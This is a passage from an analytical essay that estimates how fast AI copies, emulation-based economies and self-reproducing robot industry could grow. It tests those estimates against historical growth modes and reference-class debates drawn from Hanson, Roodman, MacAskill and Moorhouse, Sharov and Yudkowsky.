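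Large models can be copied quickly only if the copies don't vary. At two days a generation, a million generations of the Qwen model would take about 5,500 years. Tiny programs can evolve much faster. One of Hintze's lineages learned to catch falling blocks in a simple game in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours, or about 42 seconds a step. At that pace, a million steps would take 16 months. Blind evolution could therefore happen quickly in very small programs, and Hintze warns that someone could already breed one to exploit a security weakness. Blind evolution is much less likely to produce a capable AI with goals of its own.

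The *PNAS* paper predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit what its predecessors learned and improve by design. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare selection alone with selection combined with learning. Under selection alone, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt to a change if the best behavior is rare at the start. That delay disappears if individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Adaptation is fastest when they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough.

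Trying more variants helps less and less, though. In the most favorable case, the gain in speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 10,000 makes the gain about four times as large. On hard problems, the gain levels off. A thousandfold larger population would therefore not evolve a thousand times as fast, even if the extra copies did much other useful work. The model measures time in generations, so it can't be used to estimate how many years any of this would take.

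### Copies need chips

In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines*, a reply to Blackmore's claim about a third replicator, John Wilkins (2009) starts from the familiar point that DNA does nothing outside a cell. He concludes that evolution depends on reproducers, whole systems that produce others like themselves, and that accurate digital copying is only one way to do this. He also doubts that culture contains much digital information of the kind genes carry. AI programs are digital, so that objection doesn't apply to them, but his point about whole systems does. Each running program needs chips and electricity, so the time it takes to copy a program is a poor guide to how fast a population of running programs can grow.

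Copying the file is easy. A file of one terabyte crosses a connection of 100 gigabits a second in 80 seconds. If every machine that has the file passes it to one more machine every two minutes, a million machines have it within 40 minutes. After that, the number of copies depends on a simple division:

Copies running = total computation available ÷ computation per copy

Suppose a company can run a million copies today. Its stock of chips doubles every year, and better software cuts the computation each copy needs to a quarter:

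| Year | Stock of chips | Computation per copy | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 8 million |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 64 million |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 512 million |

The population grows eightfold a year, doubling every four months, while the stock of chips doubles every year. If the software didn't improve, there would be only 8 million copies in year 3. If the company preferred smarter programs to more copies, and each year's version needed twice as much computation as the last, the number of copies would stay at a million. All three outcomes are consistent with the same hardware trend, which limits the size of the population at a given efficiency but doesn't determine how fast the population grows.

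The population can also be far below the ceiling, because companies use chips for training and for other programs. It can jump within hours when companies reassign those chips. Lo and Zhao describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents found a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 checking it by computer. Unlike any biological population, such a population can be started in an afternoon and shut down when the work is finished. A new program can therefore reach the ceiling almost immediately. After that, its numbers grow only as fast as people or machines add chips and improve the software.

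In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse estimate that computation for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. The number of AI copies at a fixed level of ability could therefore grow 25-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 months. By comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of human researchers grows by no more than about 4% a year.

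The tenfold figure is probably too high, because it comes mainly from prices. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's model of late 2022, fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in less than three years. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which don't reduce the computation each copy needs. By the paper's figures, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Dividing the tenfold figure by 1.35 leaves a 7.4-fold gain in efficiency, and the population then grows about 18-fold.

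A footnote in the paper suggests even slower growth. If developers save computation by training smaller models for longer, halving the computation needed to run a model takes about four times as much effective training compute. Effective training compute was growing about tenfold a year, so the computation needed to run a model would fall only 3.2-fold a year, and the population would grow eightfold, as in the table.

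Even eightfold growth depends mostly on software becoming more efficient. Without that improvement, the number of copies would grow only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the supply of computation.

### Hanson's economy of emulations

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) models an economy that can freely turn capital, in the form of computers, into skilled labor by running brain emulations. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson concludes that the world economy would double in a matter of months.

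Today, a country can build machines much faster than it can raise and train people, so extra machines eventually stand idle for lack of workers. With emulations, a company short of workers can buy more computers to run them, so labor can grow as fast as the stock of machines.

A simplified growth model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that labor earns 60% of all income, machines and buildings earn 30%, and the last 10% goes to land and other things that nobody can make more of. Technology improves by 1% a year, and so does the number of workers. Long-run growth is then

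(1% + 0.6 × 1%) ÷ 0.7 = 2.3% a year

The division by 0.7 is there because machines and buildings multiply along with the economy, which adds to growth. If emulations do all the work, labor multiplies along with the economy too, and only the 10% for land stays fixed:

(1% + 0.6 × h) ÷ 0.1

Here h is how fast the cost of running an emulation falls. If that cost halves every two years, h is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. The results are:

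| Who does the work | Cost of running an emulation | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 30 years |
| Emulations | stays the same | 7 years |
| Emulations | halves every four years | 7 months |
| Emulations | halves every two years | 4 months |

In this model, manufactured labor makes growth more than four times as fast even if computers never improve. Falling computer prices then speed it up much more, because cheaper computers mean more workers, who produce more of everything, including computers. Moore's law strongly affects the pace, but the economy's doubling time doesn't match that of Moore's law. The pace also depends on the share of income that goes to things nobody can manufacture. If that share were 20% and labor's were 50%, the four-month doubling time would become nine months. Nobody knows what that share would be in an economy of emulations.

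The model takes h as given. Emulations would presumably do the chip research themselves, though, which could make h larger or smaller. The model also assumes that savings become new machines immediately. To double in four months, an economy would have to produce more than twice the value of all its capital every year, even if it consumed nothing. Today's economies produce roughly a third of the value of their capital each year. A doubling time of months is therefore possible only if machines can build other machines much faster than they do now.

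Growth could also be faster than Hanson estimates. As Yudkowsky points out, the paper doesn't cover minds smarter than any human, or whether they could invent still smarter ones.

### Factories that build factories

Industry could also come to reproduce itself without people. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "industrial explosion" for the rapid growth that would follow. AI would take over supervision and design, and robots the manual work of mining, building and assembly, so human labor would no longer limit the number of useful machines. Robots were not close to this in 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

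MacAskill and Moorhouse start with construction times. Without permit delays, building a power plant or an advanced factory takes about one to three years, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories can produce an equal number of new ones in two years, and three quarters of them are used for this, the total grows 1.75-fold every two years and so doubles about every two and a half years.

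This assumes more than the construction times show. A factory may take two years to build, but that doesn't mean another factory can produce everything that goes into it in two years. If it could produce only half in that time, the stock of factories would double about every four years and four months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their other estimate on what a robot could earn. A robot that works around the clock, without holidays, puts in about five times the hours of a full-time employee. If it replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year, its work is worth about $250,000 a year. They allow $25,000 of that for electricity, maintenance and other running costs. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, so the robot would pay for itself in less than six months. If the owners spent all the income on more robots, the number of robots would double in that time.

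The result depends on robots working as well as the people they replace, with almost no downtime. At half the output, the robot would take a year to pay for itself. Earnings would also fall as robots became common. If a robot's work were worth only a quarter as much, a $100,000 robot would need more than two and a half years to pay for itself.

But robots should also get cheaper. If their cost fell by 20% with every doubling of total production, as the cost of solar panels has, the $100,000 robot would cost about $2,500 by the time factories were making a billion a year. The payback time will fall only if costs fall faster than earnings, and there is no good evidence yet on whether they will.

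A short payback time also shows only that people would want to build robots quickly, not that they could. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect outsiders to invest so much that construction speed, rather than the robots' income, would at first limit growth.

They use examples from biology to show that much faster reproduction is physically possible. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs that can manipulate objects, yet under ideal conditions their total mass can double in less than a week. Flies feed on complex molecules made by other organisms, so they may seem more like a factory that receives finished parts. Duckweed, a floating plant, avoids this problem because it grows from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, and it can double in less than two days.

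The fruit fly is evidence that something complex can double in a week, but neither comparison shows when engineers could build anything similar. Organisms assemble themselves from common elements with molecular machinery that took billions of years to evolve, while today's factories need steel, motors and chips from thousands of suppliers.

The differences between these doubling times are easier to judge over a long stretch of growth. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion, for example, is a ten-thousandfold increase, or a little over 13 doublings:

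| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow ten-thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that take two years to reproduce | 2.5 years | 33 years |
| Factories that take ten months to reproduce | 1 year | 14 years |
| Robots that pay for themselves | 6 months | 7 years |
| Fruit flies | 1 week | 3 months |

Even if the number of robots doubled every six months, they would remain scarce for several years because so few exist to begin with. People would also have to build the first ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect a fairly gradual start, although AI could speed it up by designing robots and directing the people who make them.

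Materials and energy seem unlikely to stop this growth early. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, at 5.5 tons per megawatt. That is three times the amount in all known and estimated copper deposits, but the Earth's crust contains far more in low concentrations, and better panels might use less copper or none. They also estimate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the area of the oceans or deserts would supply enough energy. Real panels capture only about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches them, so they would have to cover an area several times larger.

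These figures show there is enough copper for several doublings, but not how quickly miners could reach it. Opening a mine takes years, and extracting metal from ordinary rock takes much more energy than extracting it from rich ore. If mines doubled their output every five years, robot factories could not keep doubling every six months for long, however quickly they assembled robots. Recycling and substitute materials would help, but a self-building industry has to reproduce its mines and power plants as well as its robots.

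Regulation could slow growth just as much. If permits added two years to the two-year factory cycle, the doubling time would rise from two and a half years to five. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that delays would carry large economic and military costs, and that a country that waived its permits could soon have most of the world's industry. That is plausible for a country with its own ore, power and chip factories. A country that had to import chips or machine tools would still have to wait for suppliers in countries that still required permits.

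## Extrapolating from earlier transitions between replicators

Machines have not yet replaced people as the main thing that reproduces and improves, so estimates of how fast they could multiply rest on models. But there have been earlier transitions between replicators. Life began when some molecules started to copy themselves, and much later human culture began to spread and change without genetic change. If a rate measured before one of these transitions had continued after it, that would be a reason to trust Moore's law beyond the next one.

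### A skeptic watches the first humans

In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two imaginary observers who have never met an intelligent being argue about the first humans. Natural selection has so far taken hundreds of thousands of years to produce each new complex adaptation, but the Believer expects brains with language to design complicated machines within centuries. The Skeptic had assumed that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection, and is shocked by an estimate that they could be a thousand times faster.

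The Skeptic sounds like a careful forecaster. The Skeptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that bigger brains must bring diminishing returns.Lacking the ability to build proteins by thinking, humans will, on this view, need another hundred million years to evolve some way of making things. The Skeptic also argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of human genes, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

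Even the Believer is far too cautious. The boldest prediction in the dialogue is that in a billion years, brains might take as little as ten years to design a machine with a thousand parts.

When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied that it was one, and that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended. He had chosen the analogy using knowledge that it doesn't contain. He meant it only to counter the habit of dismissing a claim because it sounds absurd. Another reader called it a brilliant parable about possibility that had no bearing on probability.

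A third comment, more relevant to timing, is that the Believer's job is easy because humans already exist. At a random earlier moment, it would have been much harder to predict when they would appear. Someone who predicted every million years that brains were about to transform the planet would have been wrong hundreds of times before being right.

### A Moore's law for genomes

*Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) extends a trend in genome complexity backwards in time, across a change of replicator. It measures complexity as the length of DNA that has a function and doesn't repeat other DNA, estimates that this has doubled about every 376 million years, and compares the growth with Moore's law. Extending the trend back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, dates the origin of life to 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is only 4.5 billion years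 old, so the paper concludes that life began elsewhere and reached the Earth as bacterial spores.

The line comes from *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006) and is based on five points. The oldest is for bacteria and similar cells, with 500,000 base pairs 3.5 billion years ago, and the newest is for mammals, with 480 million base pairs. The 9.7 billion figure uses the paper's slope, which implies a doubling every 338 million years. The data cover about ten doublings, and the extrapolation adds 19 more.

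All five groups copy their DNA by using an existing strand as the template for a new one. Sharov and Gordon themselves say that the first living things could not do this. They suggest that life started with small molecules on droplets of oil, which changed the droplets in ways that attracted or produced more such molecules. There was no general method for copying a modified molecule, so each new kind had to be made in its own way. Template copying came later and worked for any sequence. The line therefore keeps the same slope through a change of replicator, which makes it a direct test of this kind of extrapolation.

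Sharov and Gordon defend the steady rate by pointing to feedback. A larger genome provides more material for new genes, and a gene that improves copying helps all the others. They also argue that each new function takes a long time to develop by trial and error. They think evolution was, if anything, slower before template copying, which would make life even older.

The biologist Eugene Koonin, who reviewed Sharov's paper, objected that it used a single data point for bacteria and similar cells, although they were the only life for up to two billion years, and that there was no evidence that their largest genomes grew in that time. He called the method "ultra-uniformitarianism", an extreme form of the belief that nature has always worked at a steady pace. Chris Adami, another reviewer, expected the rate to change at major reorganizations, such as the move to multicellular bodies. He added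 that his own marathon times had improved along a straight line over four races, but that it would be foolish to use them to predict when he would break the world record.

Sharov answered that if bacteria had always evolved more slowly than other organisms, life would have to be even older. But Sharov and Gordon estimate that bacterial genomes doubled every 756 million years. At that rate, the first bacteria would have needed about 14 billion years to develop from one base pair, which is impossible because the universe was only about 10 billion years old when they appeared.

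Pigliucci (2013), in *Moore's law and the origin of life*, objects that the trend would not be a straight line if it included plants and fungi. Sharov had left plants out partly to follow the groups whose genomes grew fastest. Pigliucci's better objection is that the extrapolation works only if the same mechanism operated before the data begin, and Sharov and Gordon themselves describe a different mechanism for that earlier period.

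Even if the rate never changed, five points are too few to rule out an origin on Earth. In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) allowed for errors of roughly 500 million years in the dates. Such errors make the fitted line too flat, which makes life look too old. After the correction, the central estimate of life's age was still about 8.5 billion years, but the 95% range just reached 4.5 billion, roughly the age of the Earth.

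*The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact* (2024) estimates that the common ancestor of all present life lived about 4.2 billion years ago and had a genome of at least 2.5 million base pairs. Sharov's line gives a genome of about 80,000 base pairs for that date and doesn't reach 2.5 million until 1.7 billion years later. Replacing the oldest of his five points with this ancestor moves the estimated origin of life to about 15 billion years ago, before the Big Bang.

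So either life started with a long genome, which Sharov considers hopelessly improbable, or complexity grew much faster at first. If life began on Earth, it had about 300 million years for 21 doublings, or one every 14 million years, around 25 times as fast as the later trend. In this case the extrapolation failed because growth slowed, so a new replicator won't necessarily bring a lasting increase in the growth rate.

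In the other direction, Sharov and Gordon accept that the rate changed enormously. Their graph shows no difference between a mouse and a human, because what sets humans apart is not in the genome. Once they count language, books and computers, they estimate that human complexity doubles about every 20 years, nearly 19 million times as fast as the genome trend. That estimate is very rough, but no plausible correction would make the genome trend useful for predicting the growth of culture.

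### Hanson's growth modes

Instead of carrying a rate across a transition, Hanson looks at how much the rate changed at earlier ones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised in 2000, he models world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. The economist Brad DeLong had estimated it for most of that time from population, since people usually lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates, partly from genetics, and fitted a series of growth modes to the 54 data points:

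| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The first row tracks the largest animal brains rather than an economy. The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, although the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his preferred version of the model, the change from farming to industry was still under way, and growth would keep speeding up until it reached the 6.3-year rate.

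If the next speed-up is as large as one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The range is much wider under a simpler model that Hanson also fitted, which describes the same data almost as well. That model puts industry's doubling time at 15 years and adds an earlier mode with a doubling time of 58 years, so the next doubling time would be anywhere between about three weeks and four years.

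Hanson's other estimates vary too. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a range of one month to four years. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he gave a week to a month, but that article's figures, a 15-year doubling time and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, imply three weeks to three months.

Only the first of these transitions, from genes to culture, clearly involved a new replicator, because hunters, farmers and factory workers all had human brains and learned from one another. The later transitions, to farming and industry, were smaller changes than a switch to machines would be, but growth still became many times faster.

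A new way of copying doesn't always speed up growth. Hanson notes that writing, like fire and computers, did not change the basic growth rate. Writing let people copy ideas far more accurately than speech did, but by his figures the farming economy kept doubling about every 900 years.

### What forecasters would have expected

The estimates in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, show how poorly earlier growth rates would have predicted later output. Someone in 1820 who expected the economy to keep growing at the pace of farming, doubling every 900 years, would have predicted a rise in world output of about 17% by 2019. Output rose about a hundredfold, which at the old pace would have taken until around the year 7800. A hunter in 10,000 BC who extrapolated the pace of hunting would have expected the world to reach the output of 1820 in some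 two million years. Like Nordhaus's break in the cost of computing, these changes were far too large to predict from past variation.

Hanson tested his method by using only data up to 1900. The simpler model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry 40 years too late. Industry was already well established by 1900, though, so the test shows only that the models can follow a transition already in progress.

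A stricter test is to apply his method in 1700, when there had been only two earlier speed-ups, of about 150 and 250 times. It would have predicted that the doubling time would fall from farming's 909 years to about four to six years. By the late twentieth century it was actually about 15 years. The method would therefore have predicted growth roughly two and a half to four times too fast, while assuming the old rate would continue would have predicted growth 60 times too slow.

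The method is much worse at predicting dates. The economy doubled about nine times during the hunting era, and animal brains doubled 16 times before that. If farming had lasted for nine to 16 doublings, it would have ended between the years 3200 and 9700.

Hanson's dates for the next transition have the same weakness. Depending on the model and the earlier era he uses for comparison, the transition should have come in 1963, 1976 or 1996, or should come between 2032 and 2162. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) instead extends the slow rise in the share of capital used to make more capital, and reaches a date of about 2150.

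The new growth rate might be visible earlier. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode starts as a small part of the old economy and already grows at its own pace. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Anyone who knew that journals were the right indicator could have predicted the future growth rate from them.

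Today, computer hardware would be an obvious candidate for a trend that predicts the pace of the next economy, and Hanson calls its doubling time of one to two years "suggestive". But he also points out that most things that grow faster than the economy slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Journals stand out only in hindsight. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* he warns against expecting the economy to grow as fast as computing, because slower processes, such as training skilled workers, can hold the economy back.

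A new growth mode might leave little time to react. Industry arrived gradually because it also improved farming, whereas farming took over more abruptly because it competed with hunting for land and labor. Hanson works through an example in which the next transition is as gradual as the arrival of industry and the economy ends up doubling every 2.3 weeks. In that example, the economy grows by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable effect than it did in the previous two million years.

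### One accelerating curve

The same history can also look like a single process. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, which raise output, which in turn feeds more people. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, and there is no need for separate modes. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman writes this more or less as

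growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output or population and s is a constant. This is Moravec's 2003 equation with p equal to 1 + B, so any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date. Kremer found a B of about 1 for population, which makes each doubling take half as long as the last. Roodman estimates about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long.

Roodman added random shocks to his model to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He treats this as a sign that the system is unstable and doesn't expect output to actually become infinite. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a long upward trend.

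He then checked whether the model could have predicted each figure from the data before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was therefore faster than the model can easily explain, and recent growth has been slower than it predicts.

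The recent slowdown in growth makes the projected date much later. In a model like this without the shocks, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (B × growth rate). For that to happen in 2047, the economy would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had taken 19 years to double, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B moves the date to the late 2060s.

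### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the ancient data can support such a curve. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also found almost no archaeological evidence that growth had been speeding up for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump in growth at that time fits the evidence at least as well.

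Christiano, who favors continuous acceleration, concedes part of this in a reply to Garfinkel. Growth seems to speed up after AD 1, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for that year could explain this, and the real error might be larger. Christiano thinks this removes only one piece of evidence for his view. He argues that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust, so it should have to fit much better to be believed. He adds that it fits badly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth sped up over several centuries. He thinks people take the separate modes seriously mainly because they have always heard about two revolutions.

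His point about the years after 1500 is strong, and Hanson's model fits them only by making the arrival of industry very gradual. But those centuries contain one transition, and a long acceleration within it doesn't show that growth was also accelerating in ancient Egypt.

In his response to Garfinkel, Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and says that his own model's failure to predict nineteenth-century growth suggests this. He also notes that episodic growth can lead to the same outcome that his model predicts. If the next growth mode doubles the economy in days or weeks, the one after it could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds.

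Hanson's table depends on much of the same ancient data, but errors in that data affect the average doubling times less than the shape of the curve. The number of hunters rose from about 10,000 to 4 million in two million years, which gives an average doubling time of 230,000 years. If they had started at 100,000 instead, the average would be about 375,000 years, still hundreds of times as long as the farmers'. These averages don't show whether the hunters' numbers grew steadily, and Garfinkel suspects that growth before industry was mostly a mess with a rough upper limit.

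The two readings disagree more about the past than about the future. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that both allow for explosive growth this century, but finds no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. Neither reading accounts well for the slower growth of recent decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear whether a forecaster should give more weight to that slowdown or to the much longer acceleration.

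### Choosing what to compare with

Taking the outside view means predicting a case from the record of similar cases, called the reference class, without modeling its details. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, complains that in this debate everyone picks a different class and then treats the result as neutral, which he calls "reference class tennis". One blogger, taw, had grouped the expected transformation by AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that no such belief had ever come true.

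| Who | Earlier cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Five technologies for computing | The trend continues smoothly and speeds up |
| Hanson | Brains, hunting, farming, industry | The economy doubles in weeks or months |
| Roodman | The world economy since 10,000 BC | Growth keeps accelerating, towards infinity around 2047 |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the rise of human design | Change far beyond the old pace, with no figure |
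| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Nothing much happens |

The outside view is known for working well on problems like predicting when students will finish their homework. Students who expect to finish ten days early usually finish one day early, as they did the time before. Yudkowsky objects that growth modes, unlike homework assignments, are few and differ from one another.

Having only three cases is a serious problem in itself. Even if the next speed-up came from the same distribution as Hanson's three, it would have an even chance of falling outside their range. With 157 cases, the number of past assignments in Yudkowsky's example, the chance would be about 1%. Hanson's range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is therefore much less certain than it looks.

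These cases, like the famous breaks in technological trends, were listed because they turned out to matter, so they can't show how often a new replicator speeds anything up. They are better evidence of how large the change is when a new replicator does speed things up.

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that he had never tried to end the discussion and had answered Yudkowsky's other arguments at length. He again wanted to judge abstractions by their track record. By that standard, his own growth modes do fairly well on pace, while Yudkowsky's two cases include no number to check. By the end of 2026, taw's class looks the weakest, since AI already does a measurable share of AI research.

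Earlier transitions can't settle everything about the next one, because it may differ from all of them in an important way. Kurzweil's five technologies have the best data, but humans made them all, as they did Hanson's farms and factories. Yudkowsky's cases do involve a new kind of designer, but there are only two, and nobody can measure the rate of design before life began.

People who agree about what happened can still draw different lessons from it. *Surprised by Brains* argues that humans left chimpanzees behind because small differences in brains had huge effects. Hanson replied in the comments that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't pass between species, whereas people copy each other's inventions. He therefore asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to the others. Which lesson applies to programs depends on how easily they can copy one another's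 improvements. People can study this directly, but they can't learn it from fossils.
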